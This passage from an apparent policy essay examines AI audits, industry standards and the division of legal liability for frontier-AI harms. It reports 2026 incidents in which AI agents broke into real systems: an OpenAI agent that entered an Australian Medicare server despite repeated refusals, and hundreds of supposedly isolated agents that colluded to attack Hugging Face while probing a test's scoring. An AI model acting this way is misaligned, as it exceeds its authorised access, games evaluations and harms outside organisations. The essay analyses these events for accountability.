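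AI auditors may be under more pressure than those in Gujarat, because they have fewer possible clients. Only six companies signed the Accord, and an auditor with two of them as equal clients would lose half its AI business if one left. But a large accounting firm with thousands of other clients could lose a developer without much harm, while a well-known audit failure would damage its whole business. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the Enron scandal, is a warning to such firms, although Andersen's own reputation had not been enough to prevent the scandal.

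Auditing AI differs from auditing smoke in two important ways. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but AI auditors have no agreed limit for most risks, and two honest teams might get different results from the same model. The factories also had reason to respond because a regulator read the reports and could punish the factories. Under the Accord, the reports go to the company's own board, so better auditors might achieve less.

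Random assignment would be hard to copy immediately, because few organisations have the skills and secure facilities to audit a frontier developer. Other parts of the Gujarat reform would be easier to copy. The companies could pay into a common fund that hires the auditors, and a second team could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests. The companies could also adopt a rule from US company law, which Congress changed after Enron to make the audit committee of a listed company's board, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring and paying the financial auditor. The Accord only requires board committees to oversee AI auditors and receive their reports.

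Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants auditors to report to an independent federal agency rather than to Altman or Amodei. This would meet the main condition that made the Gujarat reform effective, since someone outside the company could act on bad news. Trump objects that frontier models are very complex and hard for outsiders to "get into." Private auditors would have the same problem. The agency could leave the technical tests to the auditors and use its own staff to choose them and read their reports.

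### Standards written by the largest companies

Aidan Gomez of Cohere accepts that AI needs rules but has accused the leading US developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. 李 reports that others in the industry also fear that SAFA will shut out competitors, especially developers of open models.

A standard can harm small companies even if its authors mean well, because much of the cost of an audit does not depend on company size. A $5 million audit costs 0.025% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year, but 5% for one that earns $100 million. Large developers can also write their existing procedures into a standard, so that only their competitors have to change anything.

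The developers can reply that they know the most about how frontier models fail and that they make most of the models that need strict audits. SAFA's organisers don't expect Meta or most open-model developers to be in the first round of evaluations. If that is right, the founders would at first impose burdens mainly on themselves. But SAFA would write the test for which models need evaluation later, and companies outside the founding group might have no vote on it.

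The choice of leaders won't settle the matter either. The organisers have discussed former officials from both parties, such as Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, and possible scientific advisers include Paul Christiano and METR's Beth Barnes. Some of them had not yet heard from the organisers. Christiano knows the technical problems well and advises CAISI, but he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. There are so few experts on frontier AI that many of the best qualified have similar ties to developers. SAFA could reduce the problem by giving smaller developers, customers and independent researchers a majority on the committees that set thresholds.

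A revenue test like California's would protect small companies from the fixed cost of an audit. It would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, so a better rule might offer that company a cheaper audit limited to that danger. A government could help pay for it.

OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that important choices about frontier AI should go through democratic processes. It adds that no private company can replicate the federal government's classified intelligence and weapons expertise, so a standards body of private companies would need the government to take part.

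### Several audits of the same company

A developer could soon face an audit under the Accord, another in Illinois and an outside evaluation under the EU code. The Trump administration has long objected to differing state rules. In a 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump called for one "minimally burdensome" national standard, "not 50 discordant State ones", and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

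Overlapping audit rules create duplicate work that can be avoided. Suppose three audits take 1,000 hours each, and 700 hours of each go to the same work, such as checking who can access a model's weights. Done separately, they take 3,000 hours. If the auditor does the common work once and adds 300 hours for each set of rules, the total is 1,600. Legislators could allow this by accepting one another's audits where their requirements match.

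Some overlap is also worth keeping, since a second team with different methods may find what the first missed. States could therefore share the paperwork and keep separate tests for the most serious risks.

The case for a single federal standard is strongest when one exists. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse and reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called an earlier House report on AI obsolete and agreement elusive. An executive order alone can't cancel a state law, so state rules remain unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. If either happened before Congress passed its own audit requirement, under American law developers would be left with the Accord, which any of them could abandon without penalty.

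## Who is responsible for the outcome

Auditors will miss some faults, and some of those faults will cause harm. Responsibility for that harm can mean several things. The signatories of the Accord wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This leaves open whether a company that fails to do so must pay for the damage, and whether it is less responsible once a government has tested the model.

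### Four senses of the word

Responsibility can mean:

- a duty to act, which requires someone to prevent a harm or repair its cause;
- a duty to explain, which requires someone to report what happened and answer questions about it;
- legal liability, which exposes someone to a claim for compensation or to punishment;
- moral blame, which someone deserves for a bad choice when a better one was open to them.

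The duty to act, the duty to explain, blame and legal liability can fall on different parties. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to exploit a flaw in a power company's software, and the company had left the fix uninstalled for a month. The power company had a duty to install it. The model's developer should explain how the criminal's requests got past its safeguards. The criminal deserves most of the blame, but if the police never find the criminal, the power company may be the only party its customers have much hope of suing successfully.

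The Accord mainly sets out duties to act, along with a duty for auditors and staff to report to the company's own board. It has no legal force. President Trump called it "morally binding", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, but that means only that companies that break it can be blamed. The Accord doesn't cancel any existing liability, though. A court might even treat its four layers of control as evidence of what a careful developer does, which would make it harder for a signatory that skipped one to defend itself.

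### Many hands

Engineers, managers, outside testers, officials and customers all affect what a frontier model does. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to find anyone who is responsible for the result. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands.

The way a group decides can affect how easy it is to say afterwards who could have prevented a harm. If five directors vote unanimously to release a dangerous model, each can truthfully say that the vote would have passed without them. Two people who each hold a veto and don't use it have no such excuse, because either could have stopped the release alone. Vetoes therefore make responsibility clearer, though they have the drawbacks explained earlier.

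Three tests help divide responsibility among many parties. Control means a party could have prevented the harm without undue burden. Knowledge means it knew of the danger or should have known. Authority means it had the right or duty to make the decision.

A developer usually meets all three tests for a model it runs on its own servers. CAISI may know as much as the developer about one dangerous skill, but it can't stop the release. When the Pentagon deployed Claude on its own systems, Anthropic could no longer alter the model or shut it down, so the Pentagon held much of the control. The US government used its authority to order the restriction of Fable 5, so it became responsible for whether the shutdown did more good than harm.

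If the knowledge test covered only what a party actually knew, a developer could avoid responsibility by not looking for dangerous skills in its models. Courts therefore usually ask what a reasonably careful company would have found out.

### Does government approval protect the maker?

In the United States, most claims for injury arise under state law. A victim can argue that a company was careless, that it failed to warn of a danger or that its product was defective. Courts generally treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of care but not as a complete defence. The main exception is preemption, in which federal law overrides a state-law claim.

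*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) is a strong example of preemption. A balloon catheter burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure, and he needed emergency surgery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before it went on sale. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that a clause in a 1976 statute barred claims about the safety of a device with this approval (Scalia, 2008). The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that approval blocks claims about a device's design, testing, manufacture or labelling if they would impose requirements that differ from the FDA's or add to them. A patient may still be able to sue a maker that breaks the FDA's requirements.

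The depth of the review mattered. The FDA spent about 1,200 hours on an average application of this kind. In 1996, the Court had refused the same protection to a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared through a lighter process, which averaged about 20 hours and mainly checked that a device resembled one already on sale.

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) reached the opposite result. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way and some of it entered an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but did not forbid the method. A jury awarded her $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced because she had already settled with the clinic. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three. Congress had not written a preemption clause for prescription drugs, and the maker could have strengthened its warning without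 waiting for the FDA. The Court left room for a defence if clear evidence showed that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning.

Voluntary AI testing gives a developer even less protection than Wyeth had. Congress has passed no preemption clause for it, no agency approves the model or its safeguards, and the developer can add a safeguard the day after release. A developer might have a defence if officials had forbidden the change that would have prevented the harm, for example by ordering it to keep a software flaw secret, but a clean test result doesn't forbid any change.

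Test results could still be used as evidence in a lawsuit. A clean result helps a developer show that it took care, but a jury may punish a company that released a model after a bad result, because the result shows that the company knew of the danger. Developers therefore have legal as well as commercial reasons to avoid tests that might go badly. If the results are classified, the government can also ask a court to keep them out of the case, so a developer that passed a test might be unable to prove it.

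US law has also not settled whether an AI model counts as a product, whose maker can be liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software in general as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and lets people claim for injury and certain other losses caused by defects. Following the rules gives a company a complete defence only if the rules themselves caused the defect.

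### Can a victim sue the government or its contractor?

People can sue the US government only where Congress allows it. The Federal Tort Claims Act permits many claims for careless acts by federal employees, but it excludes claims over "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve judgement about policy.

The Supreme Court explained the limits of this exclusion in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz was two months old in 1979 when he took an oral polio vaccine, caught polio from it and became almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving required safety data, and that another had approved the release of a batch that did not meet the standard. Under the Court's test, officials had no discretion to break a statute, regulation or policy that specified exactly what they had to do. If they did have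 a choice, the government was immune only if the choice involved considerations of public policy. The Court unanimously let the family's claims go ahead.

CAISI has to choose which skills to test and how long to spend on each, on a limited budget. These look like the policy choices that Congress protected, so a victim would probably lose a claim that CAISI should have tested more. A claim would be stronger if the unpublished White House framework required a particular test and an official left it out, but the victim would still have to find out about the requirement and show that a private tester would owe a similar duty under state law. The Act also excludes claims that arise from misrepresentation, and the government might invoke that exclusion if it had only told a developer that a model was safe.

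An agency that writes precise testing rules makes itself easier to sue. That gives it a reason to keep the rules vague, even though precise rules would help developers plan and help outsiders judge the work.

A company that makes equipment for the government may share some of its protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a maker of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

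1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The maker warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The government contractor defence doesn't cover a developer that releases a model to the public after voluntary testing, because the government neither specified the model nor bought it. Military sales come closer, but an "any lawful use" clause probably wouldn't be enough because it doesn't specify precisely how a model should work. The developer would have a much better argument if the Pentagon ordered it to remove a particular refusal after it had disclosed tests showing why that was dangerous. The defence therefore rewards suppliers for being open about what their models can't do safely.

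Private evaluators have no general immunity from lawsuits. A developer can sue an evaluator for breach of contract, but a stranger harmed by the model would first have to persuade a court that the evaluator owed strangers a duty of care. An evaluator with few assets may be unable to pay for a major accident, so insurance could affect who is willing to do this work.

### Why use liability and regulation together

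If courts made developers pay for all the harm they caused, a government might hardly need to regulate them. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained in two 1984 papers why courts often fail to do this. A company may be unable to pay for a very large accident. It may also escape a lawsuit because victims can't trace the harm to it or each lost too little to sue. Regulation applies before an accident, so it doesn't depend on identifying the company responsible or on whether that company can pay. But a regulator usually knows less than a company about the company's own risks, and a single standard will be too strict for some companies and too lenient for others.

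Shavell concluded that it can be best to combine a minimum standard with liability. The standard corrects the worst behaviour, and liability pushes companies with unusually high risks to do more than the minimum.

Take two developers that can do no testing, basic testing at a cost of 5, or full testing at a cost of 20. The regulator can't tell which of them has the riskier model. These are the expected harms, with the total cost to society, including testing, in brackets:

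| | No testing | Basic testing | Full testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk developer | 25 (25) | 10 (15) | 8 (28) |
| High-risk developer | 300 (300) | 150 (155) | 40 (60) |

The best outcome is basic testing by the low-risk developer and full testing by the high-risk one, for a total cost to society of 75. Suppose each developer expects to pay for only a fifth of any harm it causes. With liability alone, the low-risk developer does no testing, because spending 5 on basic testing would only reduce its expected payments from 5 to 2. The high-risk developer chooses full testing, which costs it 28 including expected payments, compared with 35 for basic testing and 60 for none. The total cost to society is then 85.

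With regulation alone, the regulator's best option is to require full testing from both developers, for a total of 88. If it requires only basic testing but keeps liability, the low-risk developer does the minimum, the high-risk developer still chooses full testing, and the total is 75. So the legal minimum can be less strict when liability also applies. This is useful for AI because officials have trouble writing a detailed standard for skills that keep changing.

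Liability adds little deterrence if a catastrophe would cause damage worth many times the developer's assets, because losses beyond those assets don't affect its choices. The case for regulation before release is strongest for such harms.

### Should compliant developers get a safe harbour?

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets certain conditions. SB 813, the California bill described earlier, would have given developers some protection if they earned a certificate. Ohio has had a narrower version for data breaches since 2018. A company that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework has a defence to certain claims that poor security caused the breach. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act would protect some developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their models. To qualify, developers would have to publish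 specified information about the models.

Supporters of a safe harbour argue that developers need to know in advance how much care is enough. A jury that has heard about a terrible accident may think the danger was obvious, even if competent testers had missed it. Developers that fear this may avoid useful products or keep quiet about problems. A safe harbour also gives companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme, an incentive that the testing framework under Executive Order 14409 lacks.

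The main objection to a safe harbour is that it removes the reason to exceed the standard. In the example above, if developers that do basic testing can't be sued, both will do only basic testing. The cost to society then rises from 75 to 170, and victims bear the harm. A standard also covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, and the developer is often the first to see a new one.

The outcome depends largely on how much testing a developer must do to earn immunity. If the law requires basic testing but gives immunity only for full testing, the high-risk developer chooses full testing and pays 20, while the low-risk one stays with basic testing and pays 7. The total cost returns to 75, but the high-risk developer's victims still get nothing from it. A legislature could reduce that unfairness by protecting compliant developers only from punitive damages, the extra sums meant to punish,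 so that victims could still recover their losses. It could also end the protection when a developer hides test results or fails to act on a danger it discovers after release.

The current US tests don't justify giving developers full immunity from liability, because the government hasn't published its standard and doesn't claim to test for every serious risk.

### The break-ins of 2026

No American court has yet decided who pays when an AI agent breaks into a computer by itself, but the year's incidents show how different kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties in practice.

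The best-documented case is the breach of an Australian government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it got the Medicare server to run its commands without a password, then read parts of program files and created a small test file.

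OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare. Nobody there noticed the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after it had found the problem. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI should have sent a preliminary warning while it investigated and corrected it later, instead of waiting a month. A rule that gave developers 15 days from discovery to report, like California's usual deadline for serious incidents, would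 have required a report by 27 August.

OpenAI had the most control, because it ran the agent and decided which safeguards to leave out. Services Australia controlled the website, an old system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. Both therefore had a duty to act, although the website's weak security doesn't excuse the intrusion. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had repeatedly received the response "no" from the site.

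Officials disagreed more about the delay than about the damage. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and ministers called the impact minor. The company later apologised and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government also has a duty to explain, which it has only partly met. It published 18 recommendations from its review but not the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

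Nobody has so far been held legally liable. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article from an AI-assisted news aggregator, reports that federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also states that the agent broke no current law, but the lack of an investigation can't establish that. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data generally requires that a person intend the access and know it is unauthorised. An agent is not legally a person, and prosecutors might struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the breach or knew about it at the time.

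The Australian government is considering a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a developer would commit the offence if its model behaved harmfully and the company had not taken "reasonable steps" to stop it. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended the breach. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The difficulty would be deciding which steps count as reasonable. An independent audit might help a company show that it took them, so a poor audit could help a careless developer avoid liability.

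Australia also plans to make developers report incidents. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes this as a decision already made, although the recommendation quoted by Bot Mutiny is only that the government "consider" it. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the planned regulator could penalise companies that don't disclose rogue behaviour quickly. HeadTopics adds that companies reporting in time can expect some protection from penalties. Such a safe harbour for disclosure would be easier to defend than one for harm, because officials and victims would learn of a breach sooner, but its terms should still let victims sue.

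OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

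OpenAI's responsibility is not divided among the 700 agents, as it might be among 700 people, because one company ran all of them and could have separated them properly or cut off their internet access. If OpenAI staff warned about security months earlier, as *The New York Times* reported, the company also had some of the knowledge that would make it blameworthy.

Outside contractors complicate responsibility more than the number of agents does. The badly configured tests behind Anthropic's summer pauses let its models into three real organisations, and a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test in May, according to the Ukrainian news article *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* on bzh.life. Some of the year's breaches happened in tests involving Irregular, a security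 company that works on cyber evaluations for AI developers.

When a contractor takes part, responsibility depends on who did what. If the contractor set up the test network and left a connection to the internet open, it had the most direct control over that mistake. The developer chose the contractor and supplied a model that could hack. If the developer could also watch the test and stop it, both had a duty to act. The developer would be better placed to explain why the model attacked real targets, while the contractor could explain the network.

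A contract between a developer and an outside tester can settle who reimburses whom, but it can't take away a victim's claim, because the victim never signed it. US courts usually don't make a company pay for harm caused by an independent contractor's carelessness. They make exceptions for especially dangerous work, and a court might put testing a powerful model's hacking skills in that category. A developer that hires a tester should therefore do its own check of the network before the test begins.

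### A missed capability

Suppose a developer gives a US agency 20 days to test a new model before release. In the developer's own tests, the model took control of a simulated water plant in 2 of 50 attempts, but the developer doesn't tell the agency. The agency tries a similar task 10 times, and the model fails each time. The agency tells the developer that it found no serious concerns. The developer releases the model, and two months later an attacker uses it to wreck $40 million worth of pumps at a real water utility.

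The agency's result was weaker evidence than it looked. If the model succeeds in 4% of attempts, there is about a 66% chance (0.96^10) that 10 attempts will all fail. If the developer had shared its result, the agency could have run 100 attempts, and the chance of them all failing would have been less than 2%. The developer therefore bears most of the blame for the failed test.

| Party | Duty to act | Duty to explain | Legal liability | Moral blame |
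|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Investigate the two successes and add safeguards | To the agency, the utility and the public | The most likely defendant | Substantial, because it knew and kept quiet |
| Agency | Test competently | To Congress and, where secrecy allows, the public | Probably immune | Little, unless it ignored its own rules |
| Attacker | Obey the law | To a court | Criminal and civil, if caught | The most |
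| Utility | Protect its controls | To its customers | Perhaps to its customers | Some, if it ignored a known flaw |

The developer would argue that the attacker's crime, not the model, caused the damage. This is a serious defence, but it is weaker when the crime was foreseeable, and the developer's own tests had shown that the model could do this.

Suppose the loss is $40 million and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the developer, 15% to the agency and 5% to the utility. If each party owes only its own share, the developer pays $8 million. The utility can't collect the other shares because the attacker has vanished and the agency is immune. States differ on whether a jury may assign fault to someone who can't be sued. If the jury must leave out the agency and keeps the others' fault in the same proportions, the developer's share rises to about 24%, or $9.4 million.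 The government's test could therefore slightly reduce what the utility recovers. Some states let a victim collect the whole award from any one defendant, in which case the developer might owe nearly all of the $40 million.

The answer would change if the agency had found the skill. If it had then warned the developer, the developer would have released the model knowing even more clearly that it was dangerous. If officials had hidden the finding to avoid a dispute with the developer, they would deserve much of the blame, but a court might still treat their decision as discretionary. The utility would have a better chance against the government under *Berkovitz* if a written rule had required 100 attempts and the tester had run 10.

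If Congress made testing compulsory, gave the agency a veto and copied the preemption clause applied in *Riegel*, the agency would have more control and authority. It would therefore take on more of the duty to act and more of the blame when it approved a dangerous model. But the utility could be left with nobody to sue, since approval would protect the developer and immunity would probably protect the agency. Congress could pair the developer's protection with a compensation fund, as it did for vaccines in 1986. A tax on each vaccine dose pays for the awards.
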